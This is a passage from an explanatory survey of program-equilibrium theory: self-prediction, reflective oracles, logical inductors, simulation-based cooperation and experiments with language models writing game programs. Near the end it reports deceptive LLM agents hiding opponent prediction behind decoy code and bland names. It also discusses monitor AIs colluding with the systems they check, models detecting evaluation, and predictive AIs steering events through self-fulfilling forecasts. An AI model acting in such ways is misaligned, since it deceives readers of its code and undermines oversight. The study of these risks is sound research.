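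However, Payor's lemma needs a stronger assumption than Löb's theorem does. Steps 1 to 4 show that any group that satisfies the lemma's assumption also satisfies the theorem's, □x → x. The agents therefore need a rule designed for the lemma. Each agent cooperates if it can prove the following: if every member can prove that everyone will cooperate, then everyone will. When all members use this rule, the assumption in step 3 holds. A group could also cooperate if each member looked for a proof that the others will cooperate, but the argument would be longer because each member would have to reason about what the others can prove about one another.

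A commenter objected that an agent with Payor's rule would also cooperate if it could prove that there is no proof of x, since the "if" clause in □x → x would then be false. Agents that use PA can't cooperate for this bad reason, because proving that x has no proof would require PA to prove its own consistency. The same limitation keeps FairBot from predicting some of its defections.

*Is there only one FairBot?* observes that with only two players, Payor's rule is equivalent to FairBot's. An agent that follows Payor's rule in PA therefore defects against DefectBot and, like FairBot, cannot predict that it will.

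### From short programs to real agents

Two programs that can read each other's code and have enough time can cooperate without first predicting their own actions. Barasz and colleagues call this setting artificial, mainly because each program gets a perfectly reliable copy of the other's code, but also because the computations could take impossibly long. So they do not think the result shows that intelligent agents in general will cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

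The results also depend heavily on which proofs the agents can find. *Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that an agent confident in both PA and PA+1 shouldn't care much which it uses, but the choice can decide whether two programs cooperate, as it does when PrudentBot meets the two kinds of FairBot. The post adds that Löb's theorem does not carry over to uncertain agents. Someone can be almost sure that their belief about x is accurate while thinking that x is probably false, so confidence in one's beliefs about x gives no reason to believe x. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt to probabilities.

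Searching for proofs is also slow. If a program tries every string in alphabetical order, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Simulation-based agents avoid the search by running their opponent's program. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't affect their theorems. If both programs started with the proof that DupocBot cooperates with itself, they could check it and cooperate in a fraction of a second. A more flexible program could search efficiently using methods from existing automated theorem provers.

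This reply works best when somebody already has the proof. For programs that aren't copies of each other, the details of the proof depend on how each program is written, so somebody must find one for each pair. Levine notes that it is still unknown how large the search limit k must be for two copies of FairBot to cooperate, and lists finding an explicit threshold for a specific proof system as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their proof-searching programs do by proving theorems about them, because running the searches would be impractical.

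For present AI systems, a more basic obstacle is that nobody knows how to prove much about what they will do. Levine says current training methods produce systems whose reasoning even their engineers often can't follow, except by reading the text the systems write while working on a problem. DupocBot cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify, so it would defect against a system that would cooperate but was too complicated to analyse. Having a system's code is therefore not enough to prove what it will do, even for an agent examining itself. FairBot's step 1 is easy because anyone can read its rule from a few lines of code, but a trained system may have no short rule to read.

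Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use the same kind of reasoning. Suppose two companies have each adopted a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will, and have inspected each other's policies, staff and culture. They could then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. Everyone at both companies reads it, sees that the prediction follows from the two policies, and acts accordingly. Unlike a contract, the document would not need any penalties, because the prediction would be self-fulfilling. This is an argument by analogy, not a theorem about companies. PA can verify from FairBot's code that FairBot will cooperate if it finds the right proof, but an inspection can only provide evidence that a company will follow its policy when it would gain more by defecting.

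## The view that approximate self-knowledge is enough

PA can prove what FairBot will do against a copy of itself because FairBot's rule fits in a few lines. An agent without such a short rule can still estimate the probability that it will take an action, or give a range of probabilities. On this view, an agent can predict itself well and stay consistent if it accepts some inexactness in a small class of cases. Three constructions make this precise. Reflective oracles answer some questions at random, logical inductors give probabilities that become accurate over time, and set-valued oracles report several probabilities at once. The main results are theorems about logical self-consistency and probabilistic self-prediction. The contrary agent, which does the opposite of whatever it predicts it will do, is a useful test of each construction.

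### Answering at random

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, considered questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with probability above p?" For programs that are sure to finish, the oracle must follow this rule:

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
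- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, at random and with any odds.

The device was meant for predictors that are part of the world they predict. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, considers every computable explanation of its data. Because it is not itself computable, it loses its guarantee of accuracy when the data come from a world that contains it (jessicata, 2015, in *Forum Digest*).

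The contrary agent can now ask the oracle whether it will go left with probability above one half. The agent goes right if the answer is yes and left if the answer is no. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The agent then goes left with probability 1 − r.

1. Suppose 1 − r is above one half. Then the oracle must always say yes, so r is 1 and the agent never goes left, which is a contradiction.
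2. Suppose 1 − r is below one half. Then the oracle must always say no, so r is 0 and the agent always goes left, which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − r is exactly one half, and the oracle says yes half the time. The rule allows this.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question by tossing a fair coin. The agent's self-prediction is "50%", and it is correct.

Bob, the rebel who refuses to do anything he hears he will do with probability 50% or more, could make any announced odds wrong because he heard an exact number. A program with a reflective oracle never gets an exact number. It can find its own probability as precisely as it likes by asking about one value after another and halving the range each time. But when it asks about the exact value, the answer is random, so it can't reliably base its action on whether its probability has reached a threshold, as Bob does.

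To prove that an oracle can follow the rule for all programs at once, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine two infinite tables. One lists the probability that each program outputs 1, and the other lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question. They then define a way to revise any pair of tables. They get the oracle's new answers by applying the rule to the listed probabilities, and each program's new probability by running it for one step and looking up the rest in the old tables. A reflective oracle is a pair of tables that this revision can leave unchanged.

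A general version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists, provided that the permitted revisions have no gaps. An oracle that had to jump from no to yes at p would leave a gap. Allowing it to randomise at p fills the gap, as a vertical line joins two steps on a graph. The same reasoning showed that a correct announcement exists for any agent whose behaviour varies continuously with its announced odds.

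### Why these agents still defect

Fallenstein and colleagues used their oracle to build agents that follow causal decision theory. An agent with two actions needs to ask the oracle only one question. It scales its payoffs to between 0 and 1 and describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the payoffs from actions 1 and 0. Averaged over the possible payoffs, this probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the average is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. Working out the payoffs may involve other agents that are asking the oracle about this one, but the oracle can answer despite this circularity.

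In Matching Pennies, two players each pick heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players could predict each other with certainty, the loser would always want to switch. With a reflective oracle, both play heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents with such an oracle always play a Nash equilibrium.

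That includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs divided by 5 and action 1 as cooperation. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 0.6 and defecting is worth 1, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth 0.2, so the probability is 0.4. Both probabilities are below one half, so the oracle must return no. Both agents therefore defect and, in the original payoffs, get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

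Each agent can use the oracle to learn what both of them will do, and all these predictions are consistent, so consistent self-prediction is not sufficient for cooperation. FairBots cooperate because their rule makes cooperation depend on a proof about the other player. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* can also use reflective oracles, but they cooperate with copies of themselves because they treat their own move as evidence about what the copy will do.

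### Choosing an oracle and computing it

The rule doesn't determine the oracle's answer to every question. Suppose the compliant agent goes left if the oracle says that it will go left with probability above one half, and goes right otherwise. The oracle can always say yes, always say no, or toss a fair coin, and the agent's response will make it correct in each case. The same happens in games. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle with which the players will play that equilibrium. Two drivers who must pick the same side of the road will therefore coordinate if they share an oracle that settles on one side, though the oracle has in effect chosen the side for them.

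In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share an oracle. They think the assumption makes more sense for a single agent predicting itself, and suggest more speculatively that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind.

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers to a guaranteed precision. If one could, the contrary agent could run it instead of asking the oracle, find out whether the oracle is more likely to answer yes or no to the question about the agent, and then do the opposite. Because the agent's action would not be random, the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong.

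However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable: a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer for every question, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. At each stage, their program considers more questions and finer probabilities, runs the programs in question a little longer, and discards any partial oracle found to break the rule. Some other reflective oracles are not limit-computable, because an oracle's answers about programs that never finish are almost unrestricted and could encode any information.

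Randomness also lets agents with these oracles learn to predict each other. John Nachbar proved that, in a wide class of repeated games, no set of strategies can have four properties at once. Roughly, players learn to predict each other, each has a nearly optimal reply in the set, the set is closed under simple changes such as renaming actions, and every random strategy in the set has a deterministic one that imitates it. The set of strategies that use a reflective oracle lacks the last property. For example, one strategy in the set does the opposite, on day t, of what the t-th program on a list is more likely to do, so if that program is deterministic, the two disagree on day t. Wyeth and colleagues show that a set can have the other three properties without this one. They also prove that some limit-computable strategies approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if the players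 start out not knowing the game or that other players exist.

### An agent that expects its own mistakes

Wyeth has also used reflective oracles to extend AIXI, the model of an ideally intelligent agent that predicts its observations but not its actions. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes self-reflective AIXI, which predicts the whole sequence of its actions and observations. It then picks the next action that looks best given what it expects to do later.

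Wyeth illustrates the advantage with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI treats its later actions as things to plan, so it would keep returning to such a room, each time planning to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out. It can also read its own code without running into the division by zero that an evidential agent faces in the five-and-ten problem, because it gives every finite history a probability above 0. Wyeth leaves open what happens when an action's probability gets very close to 0.

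The disadvantage is that the agent may distrust itself for no good reason. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to reach a neighbouring island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, staying put 6 and drowning 0. Like Professor Procrastinate, the agent should enter the water only if it is more than 60% confident that it will then swim. If it starts at 50%, it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that planned all its steps in advance would jump in, but it could not foresee the effects of radiation on its own behaviour.

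Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in its later self does almost as well as possible. The post now marks this theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair the proof, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The case for self-reflective AIXI therefore still rests mostly on examples.

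### Probabilities as prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language without needing an oracle. It revises these probabilities each day as a slow process proves more theorems. For example, if there is no quick way to work out distant digits of π, the algorithm learns to give about 10% to the claim that a particular distant digit is a 7.

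The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% is a price of 30 cents. A sequence of prices counts as a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits by trading at those prices while risking only a limited amount. Traders may use any strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time). If the prices followed a pattern of errors that such a strategy could detect, some trader would make unlimited profits by exploiting it.

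Sentences can also describe the inductor's own prices. By the introspection theorem, an inductor becomes accurate about whether a price is within a given range, except near the ends of the range. Suppose it has to estimate each day how likely it is that its price for some sentence is between 30 and 40 cents. Over time, it becomes almost certain that the price is in this range on days when it is clearly inside, and almost certain that it isn't on days when it is clearly outside. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents it, the theorem doesn't cover prices within a small margin of 30 or 40 cents. The margin shrinks towards zero over time but never has to disappear.

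The paradoxical case is a sentence such as "my current probability for this sentence is below 80%", with a new version for each day. If the price were 70 cents, the sentence would be true, and buyers would gain 30 cents per share. If the price were 90 cents, it would be false, and sellers would keep the 90 cents. Traders could repeat this every day, so the price has to move towards 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any threshold p, the probability of such a sentence tends to p.

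Each day's sentence is true or false, because the price that day is either below 80 cents or not, but the inductor can't tell which. If it became confident that the sentence was true, its price would rise above 80 cents and make the sentence false. The introspection theorem doesn't help, because the price is inside the margin that the theorem leaves out. The inductor is still right on average in the long run. Another theorem in the same paper implies that if the share of days on which the sentence is true converges, it converges to 80%.

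A contrary agent that uses a logical inductor goes left on a given day if its probability of going left is below 50%, and otherwise goes right. "I will go left today" is then a paradoxical sentence with a threshold of 50%, so the agent's probability tends to 50%. Unlike the version with a reflective oracle, this agent is deterministic. Its direction depends on whether the probability is very slightly below 50%. Anyone with enough time to run the whole algorithm can predict the agent perfectly, but the agent cannot do so in time to use the result.

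Logical induction also reduces FairBot's difficulty but doesn't remove it. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because that statement is equivalent to PA's consistency. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a theory can neither prove nor refute a sentence, an inductor based on that theory never becomes certain about it, even in the limit. So if PA proves only true sentences, an inductor based on PA can assign a probability to FairBot's defection, but that probability will always stay some distance from 100%.

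All these guarantees concern the long run. If someone set every price to zero on the 23rd day, the sequence would still qualify as a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, since it uses resources inefficiently and may take extremely long to become accurate.

### Ranges instead of single figures

Some agents have several correct self-predictions, or fixed points, and a predictor has to pick one. Rewarding the predictor for accuracy does not ensure that it picks any of them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, under reasonable assumptions about how people react to predictions, the prediction with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point.

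For example, suppose announcing a probability q that an agent will go left makes it go left with probability 10% + 0.8q. The only fixed point is 50%. If a predictor announces 50%, its squared error is always 0.25. If it announces 100%, the agent goes left 90% of the time, and the average squared error is only 0.1. The false announcement scores better because it makes the agent's behaviour easier to predict.

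Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, worries about the choice between fixed points for a related reason. An AI system that only makes predictions could still steer events by picking the self-fulfilling prediction it prefers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. An answer of 10% would make the chance 10%, and an answer of 90% would make it 90%. An answer of 80% would also be correct, but only precariously, and the question doesn't determine which of the three to report.

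Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule. It is not enough to require that the true probability, once people have heard the set, belongs to it. The set of all probabilities from 0% to 100% always passes that test, and so do {10%} and {90%} in the founder's case. Heitzig asks for more because someone who hears a set may narrow it down and act on part of it. A set C is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result from people acting on some part of C. If f(C′) is the probability that results when people act on the set C′, then the condition is

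C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.

The right-hand side can only grow when C grows, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest set that satisfies the condition. The oracle reports this set, called the least fixed point. It always contains the reaction to the empty set, which is what happens if the oracle gives no answer. To find the least fixed point, the oracle can start with the empty set, add the reactions to all subsets of the current set, and repeat. If this process never ends, the oracle may also have to add limiting values.

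For the contrary agent, suppose that it goes left if the oracle gives no answer or leaves both directions open. Its reactions are:

| Answer the agent acts on | What it does | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|
| None | goes left | 100% |
| 100% | goes right | 0% |
| 0% | goes left | 100% |
| 0% or 100% | goes left | 100% |

The oracle starts with how the agent would react to no answer, which gives {100%}. The agent's reaction to 100% adds 0%. Its reactions to any part of {0%, 100%} add nothing new, so the oracle reports that the agent will either certainly go left or certainly go right. This report is consistent, but the agent already knew it. The result depends on what the agent does without an answer. If it would toss a coin, and would also toss a coin on hearing 50%, the process stops at once and the oracle reports 50%.

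Ranges are more informative for agents whose reactions are self-fulfilling. Suppose the founder has a 40% chance if the oracle says nothing. Announcing 40% would lower her chance to about 31%, announcing 31% would lower it to about 23%, and so on down to 10%. Heitzig proves that if more optimistic answers never lead to a lower chance of success than less optimistic ones, and if the reaction to a range always lies within the reactions to its individual figures, then the smallest consistent range runs from the starting point to the fixed point this process reaches, which here is 10% to 40%. A variant of the rule that must include every self-fulfilling figure would report 10% to 90%.

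Heitzig's theorem does not cover agents that become less likely to do something as the predicted probability rises. For these agents, a range can be worse than a single figure. Suppose an agent goes left with probability 75% − q/2 when told q, reacts to the midpoint when told a range, and always goes left when told nothing. The prediction "50%" is correct and is the only fixed point. But the smallest consistent range must include 100%, the reaction to no answer, and 25%, the reaction to 100%. The oracle therefore reports 25% to 100%, even though it didn't need a range to avoid choosing between fixed points.

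The designer must also choose between the smallest set and the more even-handed variant. Another problem, which Heitzig lists as open, is that the oracle must estimate how people would react to every possible answer but only sees how they react to the one it gives.

### Borderline questions on purpose

Reflective oracles and logical inductors are inexact only on questions near a borderline. In ordinary planning, this does little harm. If Professor Procrastinate's probability of writing the review is almost exactly 60%, he may be unable to tell whether he should accept, but then accepting and declining are worth almost the same. At 61%, declining by mistake would lose him only 0.1 points.

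An opponent can make borderline questions much more common. A goalkeeper who can consult a reflective oracle will ask whether the penalty taker is more than 50% likely to shoot left, and dive accordingly. The penalty taker wants to shoot away from the dive, so the game is Matching Pennies again. The only consistent prediction is 50%, which makes every penalty a borderline case. This doesn't harm the penalty taker, who would rather be unpredictable.

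This uncertainty does harm an agent that wants others to rely on it. Suppose a supplier always delivers unless somebody bribes it not to. A rival asks a reflective oracle whether the supplier is more than 80% likely to deliver, and pays the bribe whenever the answer is yes. By the same reasoning as for the contrary agent, the supplier delivers exactly 80% of the time, and the oracle answers yes at random one time in five. The supplier can still state its odds correctly, but it can no longer promise delivery. The rival can choose any threshold and pays the bribe on only some of the orders. A customer who urgently needs the goods is worse off whenever the supplier fails to deliver.

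The attack works only if the rival can consult or work out the supplier's self-prediction. With a reflective oracle, even a rival who knows the exact odds cannot tell which orders will arrive until the oracle has answered. A logical inductor gives weaker protection because its prices are not random. It is safe in the long run from traders with fast strategies, but a goalkeeper with enough computing power could calculate the exact price before each penalty and dive the right way every time, so a penalty taker facing that goalkeeper would do better to toss a coin.

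## Does cooperation need self-knowledge, or only being readable by others?

A player is readable to the extent that others can find out how it will act, whether by reading its code, proving things about it, running it or comparing it with something they know. Being readable hurts a penalty taker, but it can help a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If others can tell that the player will cooperate if and only if they do, they have a reason to cooperate. It is less clear whether the player must also be able to predict itself. Cooperative programs differ greatly in how much they know about themselves, so comparing them helps show whether cooperation needs self-knowledge or only readability. Most of the results are theorems about program games, and the rest come from computed equilibria and a few experiments with language models.

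### Recognising a copy

Tennenholtz's program, usually called CliqueBot, cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own. The only self-knowledge it needs is a copy of its own text. It doesn't need to analyze what the text does, and it never predicts its own move or its opponent's.

CliqueBot also defects over harmless differences other than an extra space. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Daniel Filan, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines two programs. One cooperates if their texts match and otherwise defects, while the other defects if their texts differ and otherwise cooperates. The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other because their texts differ. Players who can talk beforehand could agree on a text. This is much harder for people who write their programs at different times, especially if the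 programs must also do other things.

### Running the other program

A more flexible program could run its opponent and copy whatever the opponent does. But it would never finish against a copy of itself, because each run would start another. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, proposed in 2019, solves this problem by cooperating with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program, with its own text as the input, and copies the result.

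Suppose two such programs meet and ε is 5%. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so a chain averages 1/0.05 = 20 runs, including the first. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both players cooperate and get 3. Only one of the programs needs an ε above zero, because the chain alternates between them.

A program that always defects does much worse. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with it 5% of the time, giving the defector a payoff of 5, and defects the other 95%, giving it 1. The defector averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2. A smaller ε leaves less for defectors but requires more runs. With ε at 1%, a defector averages 1.04 and a chain between two ε-grounded FairBots averages 100 runs.

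Pure defection is not the most tempting alternative, though. A player could switch to a program that cooperates with probability p. Every possible switch comes down to some value of p, because the opponent's simulation of the new program and its real run have the same odds. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the player who switched can expect

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

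If p is 100%, this expected payoff equals 3. Suppose the player instead defects one time in a hundred. It gains 2 points each time it defects against a cooperator. But the opponent's simulations of the player also defect one time in a hundred, so the opponent defects with probability (1 − ε)/100, and the player loses 3 points each time that happens. Occasional defection therefore raises the player's payoff if 2 is more than 3(1 − ε), or equivalently if ε is above one third. Since the expected payoff has a single peak, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium as long as ε is no higher than one third. When ε is 40%, a player that cooperates five times in six averages about 3.02, while one that always defects averages only 2.6. Comparing full cooperation only with constant defection would have put the limit at one half.

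The limit also depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of two thirds for a version of the game in which exploiting a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5.

The ε-grounded FairBot uses its own text only as input to the opponent's program. Copies of it run inside the chain, but as part of the opponent's program, and it receives only the opponent's move. It never predicts its own move. It also requires less knowledge of its opponent than the proof-based FairBot does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas simulation only requires running it.

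The two kinds of FairBot also cooperate with each other. Let G be the sentence "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates". PA proves that if G is provable, the proof-based FairBot cooperates. PA also proves that if the proof-based FairBot cooperates, then G is true, because the ε-grounded one either cooperates outright or copies it. So PA proves □G → G, and by Löb's theorem it proves G. Both programs therefore cooperate.

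The argument is even shorter for another program that Critch and colleagues designed, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against the ε-grounded FairBot, this statement follows directly from the opponent's rule, without Löb's theorem. The program doesn't need to know whether it will cooperate, only that its opponent would cooperate if it did. PrudentBot must be adjusted because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot does so only 95% of the time. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that the two cooperate if PrudentBot accepts a proof that the probability of this defection is at least 95%. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

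Like the proof-based FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld told Filan that he isn't sure how bad this is. An opponent might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that checks how you treat CooperateBot and treats you the same way. Defecting against CooperateBot would then make the second program defect against you. Ideally, a program would find out whether its opponent would still cooperate if it defected. But the program may not end up defecting, and reasoning about an action it won't take can lead to the same trouble as the five-and-ten problem. More self-knowledge might therefore help a program exploit opponents that would cooperate anyway, but the programs above cooperate without it.

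### What simulation can enforce

In one example from Cooper and colleagues, a program makes cooperation possible without knowing anything about itself or its opponent. The first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and the second player can keep it all or return $4. If the first player expected the second to keep it all, it would keep its $3 and the second player would get nothing.

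Suppose the second player submits a program that is always fair. The first player's program runs it twice, with fresh random numbers each time, and sends the money only if it is fair both times. This is an equilibrium in which the players end up with $4 and $2. A single test would not be enough. A program that was fair only 75% of the time would pass one test 75% of the time and average $3 when it passed. That is $2.25 overall, more than the $2 from always being fair. With two tests it would pass only 56% of the time and average about $1.69 overall, so the second player does better with a program that is always fair.

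With three or more players, the original ε-grounded design may never finish running. If each program runs both of the others, each run starts two more, and the number of runs can grow forever. At an ε of 5%, the process has only about a 5% chance of ever finishing. Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program draw a random number that determines how many layers of simulation it will run. It then gives the programs it runs altered random numbers, so that they run fewer layers than it does. The result resembles a simulated repeated game in which each program can respond to everything that happened in earlier rounds.

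Cooper and colleagues prove that if the programs share a source of randomness, this design can support any combination of average payoffs the players could reach by coordinating, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. Without shared randomness, simulation can support fewer of these combinations.

They demonstrate the limit with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. If only one tries to steal more, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. The other two can prevent this only if they both hire lawyers, in which case all three get 9. A pirate who hires a lawyer while the other two cooperate gets 9, and the others still get 10 each.

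Suppose the first pirate's program steals three quarters of the time, and bases its decision on a part of its random numbers that stays the same in every simulation. Each of the others then has at most a 75% chance of noticing, and they notice independently, so both hire lawyers only 56% of the time. The first pirate averages 10.75, which is better than 10. If the others punish by stealing as well, it still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no programs that rely only on simulation can keep all three pirates honest. Reading a program's text is more useful in this game than running the program, because CliqueBots could easily keep all three honest by hiring lawyers whenever any text differs.

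### A single number

A program may need to see much less than its opponent's full text. Duclaux and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Oesterheld and co-authors in which each program receives a single number that measures how similar the two programs are. Each program then chooses an action based on that number, possibly with some randomness.

For example, suppose each program receives a difference score d between 0 and 1 and cooperates with probability 1 − d. Two copies have a score of 0, so both cooperate. If one player switches to a program that defects with a small probability p, the score rises to kp, so the opponent defects with probability kp. As before, a player gains 2 points from each of its own defections and loses 3 from each of the opponent's, so cooperation is stable if k is at least two thirds. The calculation is the same as for the ε-grounded FairBot, with k in place of 1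 − ε.

The program doesn't need to know its own text, its rule or what it will do, but whoever measures the difference has to detect changes that affect behavior. A score that counted differing characters would barely change if a player replaced one "C" with a "D", and it could change a lot if the player only renamed its variables.

### Changes that nobody can see

Duclaux and colleagues give a precise condition under which reading is useless. In their model, each program receives information about its opponent, ranging from nothing to the complete code. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it submits, any information that program might receive, and any action, the player could substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes that action on receiving that information.

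If both players have undetectable deviations and neither chooses its program at random, the equilibrium outcomes of a program game are provably just the Nash equilibria of the original game in which no player randomises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and both cooperate.
2. The first player has another program that looks the same to the second player's program but defects.
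3. If the first player switches to it, the second player's program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates.
4. The first player now gets 5 instead of 3, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

This proof does not depend on how well either program knows itself, so cooperation would not be stable even if both could predict their own moves perfectly.

If an opponent sees only how a program behaves on a fixed set of test inputs, the program can do anything on other inputs. Duclaux and colleagues relate this weakness of testing to AI systems that can tell when someone is evaluating them. Simulation works for the ε-grounded FairBot only because its opponents can't tell a simulation from the real game.

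The results for partial transparency had to be computed. Each player chose one of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Instead of the opponent's code, each program received the probability that its opponent was each of the eight. It cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would normally cooperate with was high enough, and the total it required was its level of caution. At a transparency of 0, the probabilities gave no information about the opponent, and at 1 they identified it exactly.

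Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With a caution level of 80% and information based on how similarly the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium existed at 0.48. In simulations where higher-scoring programs become more common, every population ended up cooperating. With a caution level of 50%, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information was based on how similar the programs' code was. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

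These figures apply to eight particular programs. They also depend on the assumption that certain short proofs don't exist, which nobody has proved or disproved. If they do exist, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. Nobody has proved that more transparency always makes more cooperation possible.

Duclaux and colleagues treat their result partly as a warning. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another's work, and if the two cooperated with each other, the checker would be colluding with the system it is supposed to check. The researchers conclude that designers should pay attention to what such systems can learn about each other.

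### Learners and language models

In the examples so far, somebody has chosen each program with the opponent's reaction in mind. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) instead studies players that adjust themselves gradually. Each player has a number, and its probability of cooperating depends on both players' numbers. It rises with the player's own number and, if the coupling is above 0, with the opponent's. The coupling is how much the opponent's number matters relative to the player's own, so at 1 the two matter equally. Each player repeatedly changes its number in whichever direction raises its own payoff.

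When both players start at a 50% chance of cooperating, a small increase in a player's own cooperation lowers its payoff by 1.5 points per unit, while the same increase in its opponent's cooperation raises it by 3.5. The players therefore start moving towards cooperation if the coupling is above 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. Near full cooperation, the loss rises to 2 and the gain falls to 3, so they keep moving towards it only if the coupling is above two thirds, the same figure as before. With a coupling of 0.5, two identical learners would stop at about a 67% chance of cooperating.

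In another version, Todorov and colleagues let the players learn the coupling as well. Players that started with a strong coupling learned to cooperate, but those that started with none did not reliably discover the coupling. So learning may not produce mutual readability even if it would benefit both players.

Language models can take part in program games by writing the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models can read such code. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from the Axelrod library, would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with gibberish. Models did worse on strategies that involve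 chance. Much stronger models are now available, so these scores are best read as a minimum.

They then had pairs of agents built on Kimi K2, an openly available Chinese model, write programs to play each other. Each of ten runs had ten stages. At each stage, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program. The two new programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with access to the other's current code. Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped.

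The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents themselves still read the opponent's last program, but they wrote new ones that responded mainly to the opponent's moves. A second model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of later strategies as developed independently of the opponent's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and often settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

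Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to work out which types of agent would spread in a large population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour, the agents that simply maximised their score took over.

The deceptive agents show that readable code can still mislead. One of them, playing the coin game, planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide that it was doing so. Its written plan included a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule, and bland names to keep a casual reader from noticing the prediction. The finished program left out the decoy but kept the prediction and the bland names.

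A smaller experiment tested cooperation based on similarity. In each of ten matches, two agents built on DeepSeek-V3, another openly available Chinese model, independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, and the programs then played 20 rounds. They cooperated in 85.5% of their moves overall, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This is weaker evidence for similarity-based cooperation than it looks, because the instructions suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat. The programs could therefore have cooperated without comparing their code.

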